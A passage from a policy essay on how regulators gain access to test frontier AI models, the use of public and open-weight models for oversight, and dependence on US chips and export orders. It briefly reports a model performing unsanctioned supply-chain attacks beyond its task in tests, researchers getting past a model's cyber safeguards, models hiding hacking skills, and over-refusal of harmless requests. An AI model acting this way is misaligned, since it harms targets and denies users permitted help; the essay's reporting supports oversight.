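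The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most powerful models, had to answer extra questions. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could provide some of the information that an investigator would otherwise seek in staff interviews.

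OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the summer's hacking incidents. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. This is a good argument for legal powers, since the office did not have to settle for what the companies offered. The Commission's first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of model use. In November it asked the two companies for more, including the number of incidents and where they had affected the EU, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

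These steps have produced written answers, but a company that misunderstands its own model could answer every question honestly and still mislead the office. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example by checking evaluation results and how much computing a company used.

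The Act may also not cover models that are still being tested, which is when access matters most. The incidents happened while the companies were testing their models, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the AI Office could inspect a model on sale in Europe but might have to wait to inspect a more dangerous one still in the laboratory. The office's powers also don't give every European agency prompt access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to wait for access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.

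### Voluntary access in Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute began work without a legal power to demand models, and has relied on developers' cooperation. Hurel and colleagues report that it assessed 30 models from 2023 to 2025. It has much more access than an ordinary customer. For the Zero Energy test, for example, it could use OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled.

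The AI Security Institute has also tested models before their release. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes an earlier test of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside its assigned task, again without the filters meant to block such activity. The model did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The institute published this unflattering result, so voluntary access does not necessarily lead to favorable reports. But a developer that disliked the findings might offer less access next time, and outsiders could not easily tell whether that possibility had influenced what the institute chose to test.

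The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models before release, under voluntary agreements with frontier developers. In 2025 the government directed it to focus on national security, including hidden weaknesses in AI systems from rival countries. A consumer regulator worried about an American chatbot's advice to teenagers would therefore have to get its evidence elsewhere.

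The White House's AI task force has since given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This should lead to more people examining the models. However, auditors who depend on a company for their next contract have a reason to be lenient, so it matters who chooses them and who sees their reports.

METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out substantial tasks, avoids part of this problem by not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations. But companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it free access to models and compute credits, which cover the cost of using their services. A company could withdraw the credits after a critical report. A public grant would let METR buy the same service at the normal price, but only a legal right to test the model would prevent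 the company from refusing to sell it.

### Three bills in the US Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three bills that would replace some of these voluntary arrangements with legal duties. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues describe the main differences between the bills.

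| Bill | Who would test models | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators placed inside AI companies | Models must meet safety standards set by the government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

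The SAFE AI Act would offer the deepest access. Its evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before release, avoiding the gap that lawyers see in the European law. The bill would also let CAISI require companies to keep a set level of human oversight and limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. This would give CAISI considerable power over companies that now cooperate with it voluntarily.

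Evaluators who work inside a company can speak to its engineers and notice things that would not appear in a report, but they may also come to share the company's outlook. The United States already stations supervisors inside its largest banks, and critics have raised the same worry about them for years. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, although each newcomer would have to learn an unfamiliar system.

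The verification organisations in the other two bills would be more independent, but they would need enough money to turn down a client. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, written before he introduced the MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted legislation to make them compulsory.

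None of the three bills is close to giving anyone access. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican, is the only one with support from both parties. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents it as a minimum that states could exceed, with fines for violations and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If the bill became law in January 2027, evaluators might not enter the companies until July 2028.

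### What evaluators need besides access

Supporters of public AI can accept all of this. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) describes public AI as both an alternative and a complement to regulation, and the best reply to the sceptics is that it is a complement. A regulator can do little with a right to test a model if it lacks the machines, tools and trained people to do so, and if it borrows them from the company, it gives up some of its independence.

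The British tests show why evaluators need tools. Zero Energy required a network of simulated company computers. For its earlier test, the AI Security Institute used Petri, a tool that uses language models to simulate the tested model's entire working environment. If an evaluator used the tested company's own models for this, the company would be supplying part of its own test. Using a capable open-weight model on a public computer would avoid that.

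Open models are also useful for developing methods and training staff. An instructor could train a small open model to give bad advice whenever a certain phrase appears, then ask new evaluators to find the phrase. Because the instructor knows the answer, the exercise tests whether the evaluators and their methods are reliable. Doing the same with a closed model would require the developer's help. A regulator whose staff had never inspected a model's activations could not make good use of a legal right to inspect Claude's.

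Methods can carry over from small models to large ones, though not automatically. Tlaie and Farrell mention sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret. Researchers at Anthropic tried the technique on a very small model before scaling it up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The example supports both sides, because the early work needed no frontier model but the later work depended on access that only Anthropic had.

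Public computers could also help with the security problem. Regulators do not want a developer to see secret test questions and train its next model on them, and the developer does not want outsiders to copy its weights. A public data centre with secure enclaves could hold both without revealing either side's secrets to the other. It would need far fewer chips than a laboratory training its own frontier model. Developers would still have to trust its security, and many would probably use it only if the law required them to.

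### Where the two programmes compete

Whether public infrastructure takes money away from hiring evaluators depends on its size. An experiment of 8,000 GPU-hours, like the study of flattery described earlier, would cost €24,000 at €3 an hour. That would pay an evaluator who costs €500,000 a year for about two and a half weeks, and it would be money well spent if the experiment could improve a regulator's tests. Repeating the Apertus training run would cost about €26 million, enough for 53 evaluators for a year. For testing closed models, that money would be better spent on the evaluators, though a country might want the model for its courts and offices anyway. The €10.5 billion a year for the European laboratory would pay for 21,000 evaluators, far more than anyone could recruit.

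The sceptics are therefore largely right to doubt the case for a public frontier laboratory built mainly for oversight. But they are wrong about modest amounts of public computing and open models for overseers to practise on, because these make legal access to private models more valuable.

Political effort is harder to divide between access rights and public computing. Companies oppose rights of access, while a supercomputer brings jobs and research money, so a government may be tempted to build a supercomputer and present it as oversight. In California the reverse has happened so far. The duties on developers are in force, but CalCompute still lacks funding.

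Competition for people may be a bigger problem than competition for money. The engineers who could run a public model project could often examine private models too, and few of them want a government salary. Governments could reduce the conflict by letting staff move between public model projects and oversight work. An engineer who had spent two years on Apertus would know where training goes wrong and which records a developer should have, and could use that knowledge at the AI Office.

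## How far public models lag and what overseers can do with them

An overseer who runs a public model gives up some capability in exchange for control, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the task. A tool that translated immigration files well last year will still do so after OpenAI releases a better model. But an evaluator who has to test that new model may need help from a model almost as capable.

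### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the number of days between the release of an open-weight model's weights and the release of the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score. The scores come from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. When the weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, it matched a Claude model released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

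Most other estimates are longer than Kimi's 93 days. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own capability index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber skills.

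*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public, but by eight to ten months when they are private. A likely reason is that published questions end up in training data. An audit office's files are more like private test questions, so the longer lag is probably the safer estimate.

### Public models are further behind

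Kimi and Ergo come from companies, and models from public institutions trail them by a wide margin. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the new Swiss model, compares that model with EuroLLM and several open-weight models from companies. The scores below are percentages, measured with every model's reasoning mode off.

| Test | What it measures | Apertus 1.5 70B | EuroLLM 22B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
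|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of academic and professional subjects | 56.4 | 49.1 | 71.1 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 32.1 | 32.1 | 58.5 | 61.8 | 72.1 |
| DROP | Finding and combining facts in a passage | 60.7 | 52.1 | 70.5 | 82.4 | 72.6 |
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions, such as a word limit | 87.8 | 71.2 | 90.2 | 88.0 | 90.9 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 64.0 | 43.2 | 75.0 | 89.6 | 96.4 |
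| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 70.3 | 51.6 | 85.0 | 96.2 | 92.0 |
| SwitzerlandQA | Knowledge of Switzerland | 69.8 | 66.3 | 74.2 | 74.3 | 77.8 |

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4 have less than half as many parameters as the larger Apertus but score far higher on most of these tests. GPQA gives four possible answers to each question, so a score of 32.1 is not much better than guessing. Even Meta's Llama 3.3, released in December 2024, beat Apertus 1.5 on 17 of the 19 tests in the main comparison, although Apertus 1.5 came out 19 months later. This fits an estimate in Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* from Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a company that builds tools on Apertus. He thinks the first version was already about two years behind the best American models when it appeared.

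Apertus nearly matches Gemma on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions. On IFBench, a harder test of the same skill, Apertus scored 25.7% and Gemma 50.3%. This skill matters because an oversight office can supply missing knowledge in a document but can do little with a model that ignores its instructions.

Full openness explains only part of the gap. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that truly open developers have to do without some data, which lowers performance. But K2-V2, the fully open model from Abu Dhabi, is the same size as the larger Apertus model and scored 73.3% on MMLU-Pro. It scored only 31.1% on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, so it would be poorly suited to office work.

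A direct comparison with the leading closed models is harder to find. None of the seven tests in the table is among the nine in the current Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which uses more difficult tasks. Artificial Analysis' page on the first large Apertus model gives no score and lists no public interface for running it.

### Translating and searching documents

Public models come closest to company models in translation. Xu and colleagues tested the smaller Apertus on Swiss government texts in German, French, Italian and English. Software that estimates translation quality on a 100-point scale scored it within 0.6 points of Gemma 4, a model nearly four times its size, in all 12 directions. EuroLLM was within 0.3 points. In a separate test, bilingual readers gave Apertus 77% for translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, and EuroLLM 3.5%. The readers came from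 the Apertus team and its professional network but did not know which model had produced each text.

The canton of Ticino uses Apertus in-house to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider, CSCS reports. The migration office benefits most, according to Swissinfo, because it handles personal papers in several languages and needs strong data protection. An ombudsman who receives complaints in several languages has similar needs. CSCS helped to build Apertus and Artificialy sells work based on it, so an independent count of translation errors would be better evidence than their praise. A human translator should still check any passage on which a decision depends, because a mistranslated date can change the outcome of an asylum case.

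Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus user community, told Swissinfo he knew of at least 70 outside deployments. Bajour, an online newsroom in Basel, uses one of them to help oversee politicians. It runs Apertus locally and has built a tool for searching years of cantonal parliament transcripts. Journalists use the tool to follow a politician's positions over time and find contradictions between what the politician said and later did. CSCS says this would otherwise take days of manual research.

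The job suits a modest model, because the journalist can open the transcript and check a quotation before publishing it. Omissions are harder to catch. If the tool misses the one speech in which a politician changed position, the journalist has no reason to look for it. Bajour could estimate how often this happens by having someone read a sample of transcripts in full and comparing their findings with the tool's.

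### Answering questions from official sources

Many office tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search engine finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Liip (2026), a digital agency that used this method to build a chatbot for questions about the city of Zurich, compared Apertus 1.5 with GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family.

Liip's software rated 59% of 287 Apertus answers as good, compared with 87% of 216 Luna answers. Apertus averaged 0.56 and Luna 0.84 for faithfulness, the software's score for how closely an answer sticks to its source documents.

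Besides running a different model, the Apertus version used different search software and received half as much retrieved text, because Liip wanted to limit its cost. When asked who the mayor was, Apertus replied that the documents did not contain the name, which Liip attributes to the search. The gap was narrower on 25 real questions that Liip put to both systems, with good answers to 76% from Apertus and 92% from the other system. Better search software would probably improve Apertus's results further.

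The low faithfulness score should still worry an overseer, because a plausible sentence with no basis in the file could end up in an audit report. The office could require the tool to quote the passage behind each claim so staff can spot the unsupported ones.

*Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (Branco, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from Portugal. The team, from the University of Lisbon, worked with the agency responsible for gov.pt, the government's web portal, where a large technology company's chatbot helps people find their way around more than 2,300 public services. The researchers copied about 2,300 of the portal's pages and built a competing chatbot that runs on local machines.

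When someone asks the local chatbot a question, the search software compares it with the text of the pages, by shared words and by meaning. The model reads up to ten of the closest titles and determines whether the question is about public services. If it is, the model receives up to three of the most relevant pages and writes an answer. Otherwise it replies that the question is outside its area.

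The test had 292 questions. The researchers wrote 125 questions that the portal could answer and 21 that it could not, then added a wordier version of each. Llama 3.3 compared every answer with the correct one and rated their similarity from 0 to 5.

| System | Short questions | Wordy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Local model, 70 billion parameters, with the portal's pages | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| The portal's own chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 |
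| Local model, 70 billion parameters, without the pages | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Local model, 8 billion parameters, with the pages | 2.84 | 2.70 |

The best local system was about as good as the commercial one. The portal's pages helped a lot, but the small model still performed poorly with them. In a second test with 61 questions that a government chatbot should not answer, such as a request to diagnose depression, the best local system declined 98% and the commercial one 100%. The local system's main fault was too much caution. It wrongly treated 6% of the questions about public services as outside its area and gave no useful answer.

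The local system's near tie with one commercial chatbot does not show that it matches the best closed models. Branco and colleagues collected the chatbot's answers by hand in October 2025 and had no details of the model behind it. Their own model, Gervásio 70B, is Llama 3.3 with further training in Portuguese. Llama 3.3 also judged the answers, so it may have favoured those written in a style like its own.

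Ten Nvidia L40 chips served 100 people at once, with 95% of answers of about 75 words arriving within 30 seconds. With 500 people, 95% arrived within 89 seconds. The paper calls the system affordable but gives no prices. At an assumed €8,000 per chip, the ten would cost €80,000, which many audit offices could afford, though the rest of the machine and the staff would cost extra.

### Long files, false answers and refusals

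The larger Apertus can take in a court file of nearly 200,000 words, but it does not use all of it reliably. Xu and colleagues ran it on RULER, a test in which a model has to find and combine facts scattered through a long text. It scored 92% at about 8,000 tokens, 66% at 128,000 and 46% at 256,000. Qwen3.5 27B scored 95% at 256,000. A court could split the file into 32 parts short enough for Apertus to handle well, but the model would miss a contradiction between statements in parts 3 and 29.

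Apertus is also unreliable when it has no documents to work from. On short factual questions, the larger model answered 23% correctly and 60% incorrectly, and declined the rest. The first version answered 54% incorrectly, so the new release is not better at everything. An office would have to repeat its own tests before each upgrade.

Apertus 1.5 also refuses too many harmless requests. Xu and colleagues tested it with requests that sound dangerous but are mostly innocent. The larger model refused 3% of them early in its final training and 68% by its release. Some of the requests do deserve a refusal, but a fraud investigator who asks how people hide income could well get no answer. The team published the model at several stages of training, so the investigator could switch to an earlier version, but it is weaker in most other respects.

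### Running a stronger company model on public machines

A public body can avoid much of this gap by downloading a better model from a company and running it on a public computer. It does not need the largest model. Qwen3.5 27B fits on a single H100 chip and beats Apertus on every test in the table above. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and would fill the memory of about 14 H100s at one byte per parameter.

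The body would keep several advantages of a public model. Its documents would stay on machines it trusts, and the company could not withdraw or alter the copy. In the earlier tenancy example, an auditor could still show that the model was biased.

An auditor who finds bias in an open model usually cannot trace it to its source, because companies seldom publish their training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. An overseer who suspected that a Chinese developer had trained its model to avoid certain subjects could confirm the avoidance by asking about them, but could not find the training examples that caused it.

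This loss matters little when a clerk uses the tool to find an invoice and then reads the invoice. For most internal work, therefore, a company's open-weight model running on a public machine is the better choice. The weaker but fully open model is worth using mainly in courts and other places where people have a right to contest the result.

### Testing developers' models and research

A model with very little capability can do some of the work of testing a developer's model. Xu and colleagues used a classifier built on Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, to decide whether a model had complied with a harmful request. Recognising that a reply contains instructions for making a bomb is easier than writing instructions that work, so an old public model might grade thousands of replies from a new closed one.

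Other grading takes more judgement. The Apertus team used Llama 3.3 and Qwen3.5 as judges when it tested its own model, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for some comparisons. Apertus might still make a decent judge, but an evaluator should first test it on answers experts have already graded.

Public models fall short when evaluators need them to act, for example by attacking a simulated network or playing a convincing user over hundreds of steps. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy told Swissinfo that Apertus is not yet as good as other open-weight models at multi-step tasks. Even the best open-weight models may not be enough. In the Zero Energy test described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeded, though they came out less than five months apart. A model that lags by six months in cyber skills can therefore fail every time at a task that a newer model always completes.

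In research on how models behave, access to the training process often matters more than the model's skill. For example, anyone can see from the published stages of the larger Apertus model that its refusal rate was 3% after the first stage of final training, 25% after the second and 68% after the third, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. A researcher could change those pairs and repeat the third stage, which an outsider could not do with Claude or GPT.

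The method is limited because a weak model cannot show behaviour that depends on capabilities it lacks. For example, a researcher studying why some models hide their hacking skills needs a model that has those skills.

### What a public model costs

Swiss AI's sample settings run the larger Apertus model on four GPUs. At €3 per GPU-hour, running them all year costs 4 × 8,760 × €3, or about €105,000. If an office's 200 staff each ask 50 questions a day for 220 working days, they ask 2.2 million questions a year, at about 5 cents each. If they each ask only five a day, the cost per question rises to about 48 cents, because the GPUs cost the same when they are idle.

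Buying answers from a large provider is often cheaper. Liip paid roughly four times as much per token for Apertus as for GPT-5.6 Luna, although both ran on commercial services. Staff can also cost more than chips. Two engineers at an assumed €150,000 each would cost almost three times as much as the four chips.

Training is much more expensive, but one country can do it for many users. The 10 million GPU-hours that went into the first Apertus and related research would cost €30 million at the same price. The report on version 1.5 lists 26 people in its core team and leadership. The European laboratory blueprint assumed €500,000 a year per person, which is generous for university staff. At that rate, the team would cost €13 million a year. A completely new model every two years would cost about €28 million a year in total, and a new one every year €43 million.

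Updating an existing model costs less than training a new one. Version 1.5 of the larger Apertus model was trained on 2 trillion tokens in addition to the original's 15 trillion. If each token needed as much computing as before, the main phase of the update took about 800,000 GPU-hours, worth €2.4 million. However, an update keeps the old architecture, and the team plans to release Apertus 2.0 in 2027.

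Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of combined capital spending for 2026, according to figures Fortune published in October. That averages $84 million an hour, though not all of it is for AI. Producing a new Apertus every year would cost about as much annually as the four companies spend in half an hour.

A public programme like Switzerland's cannot expect to close a gap this large. It does not need to for translation or searching transcripts, because existing models are already useful for those tasks. Spending €43 million a year would be absurd for a single audit office, but 500 public bodies sharing the cost would pay €86,000 a year each, which is less than the chips to run the model would cost them.

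## Dependence on chip makers, cloud companies and foreign governments

A public body that helps fund a model like Apertus gets a copy that nobody can take back. Anthropic and OpenAI do not sell such copies of their best models. The value of having one became clearer in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from every customer within hours. But a public model still runs on chips from American companies, and sometimes in an American company's data centre.

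### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

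On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

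The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that weaker models already on the market could find the same ones. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, former White House AI adviser David Sacks thought the flaw was much more dangerous than Anthropic suggested and said that the company had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

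On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back the next day with a stricter filter. Customers had lost access to it for more than two weeks, after three days of use.

In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis rejects the view of many European politicians that the order was a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. American customers lost the models too, and the government seems to have wanted them offline for everyone. Export control was the quickest legal tool available, and it applies to foreigners because of how the law defines an export. This reading is persuasive, but it should not reassure overseers much. A regulator could still lose access to a model it relies on because of a dispute unrelated to its work, and American regulators were as exposed to this on 12 June as European ones.

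Even with a strong legal case, an audit office with a report due in June would have needed another model, because the courts would have been too slow to help. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that letting a foreigner use a model counts as an export, because the user never sees its weights or code. One company made a similar argument in a lawsuit on 23 June, but the government lifted the order a week later.

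### ENISA's wait for Mythos 5

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, wanted to test Mythos because the model might help attackers break into European computer systems. Reports differ on whether the agency already had access when the order came. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) and the summary of Constantin's article *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) both list ENISA among the organisations that lost access.

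ENISA almost certainly lost the prospect of access in June, not a tool it was already using. Before the order, Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that Anthropic had offered access after meeting the European Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, but that an ENISA official had confirmed the agency was not yet using the model. An ENISA source quoted in Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* said future access had "not yet been confirmed" because the two sides were still negotiating security arrangements. Days after the order, The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* still described only an offer.

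A European Commission spokesman confirmed on 10 September that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had begun testing Mythos 5. This was 72 days after the US government lifted its controls on the model, so those controls explain only part of the delay. Mythos 5 had at first returned only to approved American organisations, and the EU was still negotiating terms with Anthropic. By September there was a newer version, 5.1, which ENISA did not receive, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. An insider said Britain's AI Security Institute had not received it either.

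ENISA had already received other frontier models to test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). The Commission is building a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026, which could shorten future negotiations over security. But neither the platform nor the EU's new legal powers to demand access would allow an American company to ignore an export order from its own government.

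### What a public model would have changed

If an ombudsman's office had started using Fable 5 on 10 June to translate and summarise complaints, the tool would have stopped working two days later. With Apertus on its own machine, the office could have carried on as usual.

In this case the benefit would have been small, because the office could have switched to Opus 4.8. Staff would have had to change the settings of any internal tool that used Fable 5 and test the replacement. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised its clients to find every tool that relied on the withdrawn models and to record what they used instead. Such records are especially important to an overseer. If Fable 5 had summarised May's complaints and Opus 4.8 had summarised June's, an apparent rise in complaints about police conduct might only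 reflect the change of model.

A public model would be more useful if an order covered all of a company's models, or several companies at once. DW reports that, around the same time, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. An office that relied on Claude and kept GPT as a backup could have had both restricted by the same government.

ENISA could not have used Apertus to find out what Mythos 5 was able to do. A stronger open-weight model might have helped with the narrower task of judging the flaw behind the order. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. An agency with a copy of such a model and the Amazon report could have tested part of Anthropic's defence itself, but it could not have checked whether the technique unlocked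 anything more dangerous in Fable 5.

### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague had a similar problem a year earlier with ordinary office software. In a February 2025 order, President Trump accused the court of unfounded actions against the United States and Israel and imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, 2025), an Associated Press article published in May, cited court staff as saying that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address. Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

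Microsoft gave a different account. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's account being disconnected. *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that the company later apologised to a British parliamentary committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the case, but maintained that the court decided which users had access.

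These versions are partly compatible, because the staff were describing one person's account and Smith was describing services to the whole court, but they still disagree about who made the decision. That disagreement has limited bearing on the court's independence. Even if the ICC disconnected its own prosecutor, it did so after sanctions by a government that objected to its investigations. Microsoft could also have been willing to serve the court and still have had to obey American law.

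The court then decided to replace Microsoft 365 with openDesk, an open-source office suite, on about 1,800 workstations, according to Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (2025). ZenDiS, a company owned by the German government, develops openDesk. The court will therefore depend partly on Germany instead, but because the code is open, it could keep using the software and pay somebody else to maintain it if ZenDiS stopped work.

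In August 2026 the ICC invited companies to express interest in supplying "frontier models via an AI Gateway / Router Platform", according to its *EOI 135082 AI model access of frontier models via an AI Gateway* (2026). A gateway is software that passes a user's request to one of several models, so the court could change models without rebuilding its tools. The notice does not name any developers. If the court chose only American ones, new sanctions could affect all of them at once. If it also ran an open-weight model on its own machines, the gateway could send requests there instead.

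### American chips in European machines

The large public AI machines in Europe all use chips from American companies, even when a European company assembled the computer.

| Machine | Country | AI chips | Assembled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alps | Switzerland | 10,752 from Nvidia | HPE (United States) |
| JUPITER | Germany | About 24,000 from Nvidia | Eviden (France) |
| Leonardo | Italy | About 13,800 from Nvidia | Eviden |
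| LUMI | Finland | About 11,900 from AMD | HPE |
| MareNostrum 5 | Spain | About 4,500 from Nvidia | Eviden |
| Isambard-AI | United Kingdom | 5,448 from Nvidia | HPE |
| Dawn | United Kingdom | About 1,000 from Intel | Dell (United States) |

Isambard-AI and Dawn are part of Britain's AI Research Resource, and the machines in Germany, Italy, Finland and Spain are part of the EU's EuroHPC network. LUMI uses AMD chips, which shows that a public laboratory can manage without Nvidia. But AMD is also American, so a US export rule could apply to both companies' chips.

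The US Commerce Department can send a company a confidential letter that immediately requires a licence for a particular export. Rozenshtein notes that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and it used one against Anthropic in June. A letter could in principle also delay a shipment to a Swiss university. That seems unlikely while relations are reasonably good, but export rules have come close to limiting chip sales to friendly countries before.

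In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that capped exports of advanced chips to most countries, including Switzerland, Poland and more than a dozen other EU members. Without special permission, each could have bought about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's H100 generation by the end of 2027. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. The cap would have allowed Switzerland to build more than four further machines the size of Alps. But it would have seriously hindered an AI Gigafactory in Poland, since the EU expects each Gigafactory to have around 100,000 chips.

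An existing machine would take years to wear out even if chip deliveries stopped completely. If 5% of the chips in a cluster of 1,000 failed each year and nobody could replace them, about 857 would be left after three years (1,000 × 0.95³) and about 774 after five. An audit office that needed four chips to run Apertus would still have plenty. A team that wanted to train the next Apertus would be worse off, because it would have fewer chips, all of them old, while private developers moved on to better ones.

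A supplier can also stop repairs, software updates and technical advice. American equipment companies withdrew staff from some Chinese chip factories in 2022 after new US export rules. Without security updates, a computer becomes risky to connect to the internet within months, though an office could disconnect it and still read its files. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. That year, members of Congress proposed requiring exported chips to have a feature that reveals their location. The feature would not switch anything off by itself, but a public laboratory should find out what it can transmit or receive before buying chips that have it.

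### Companies that host public models

A public model may also depend on a private company to run it. The Public AI service that hosts Apertus, for example, built its system with Amazon Web Services and Intel. Its donated computing comes from several countries, so the service could survive the loss of one donor, but several could pause their contributions at once, as happened at NAIRR. The Apertus team distributes the weights through Hugging Face, another American company. If the site became unavailable, an office that had already downloaded the weights could keep using them but would need another source for the next version.

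A data centre's location does not determine who controls it. In February 2026 a British MP asked Microsoft whether the UK should worry about how deeply the company's products are embedded in government. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, replied that its infrastructure in Britain is "not on wheels", in evidence published in the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). Microsoft could still close an agency's account without moving any servers, so his reply only addresses the fear that the company will remove its infrastructure. Milward also said that only 1,800 of the roughly 10,000 AI services on Microsoft's cloud were available from within Britain.

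EU Gigafactories could create a similar problem, since global cloud companies that serve as anchor customers may keep control of the capacity they use. An overseer should therefore check who can cut off its access to the machines, as well as where they are located.

### Stopping deliveries and switching off a system

The most urgent risk comes from a supplier that can stop a system already in use. If a supplier can only refuse future deliveries, the overseer has time to find a replacement.

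| What the office uses | What an outside supplier could stop | When the office would notice |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model through its developer's service | The model itself | The same day |
| Apertus on a rented American cloud server | The server, but not the office's other copies of the weights | The same day |
| Apertus on the office's own machine | New chips, repairs and software updates | After months or years |

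Anthropic could disable Fable 5 because every request had to pass through servers it controlled, where the weights were stored. Downloaded weights are files of numbers that a computer loads into its chips' memory and uses, with ordinary software, to calculate an answer. The computer does not need to contact the developer, so the developer cannot switch the downloaded model off.

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the larger Apertus model take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If an American cloud company closed an office's account, the office could copy the weights to a new host in about 20 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. Renting suitable chips and reinstalling the software might take several days, especially if demand for chips was high, but the office would have the same model when it resumed work.

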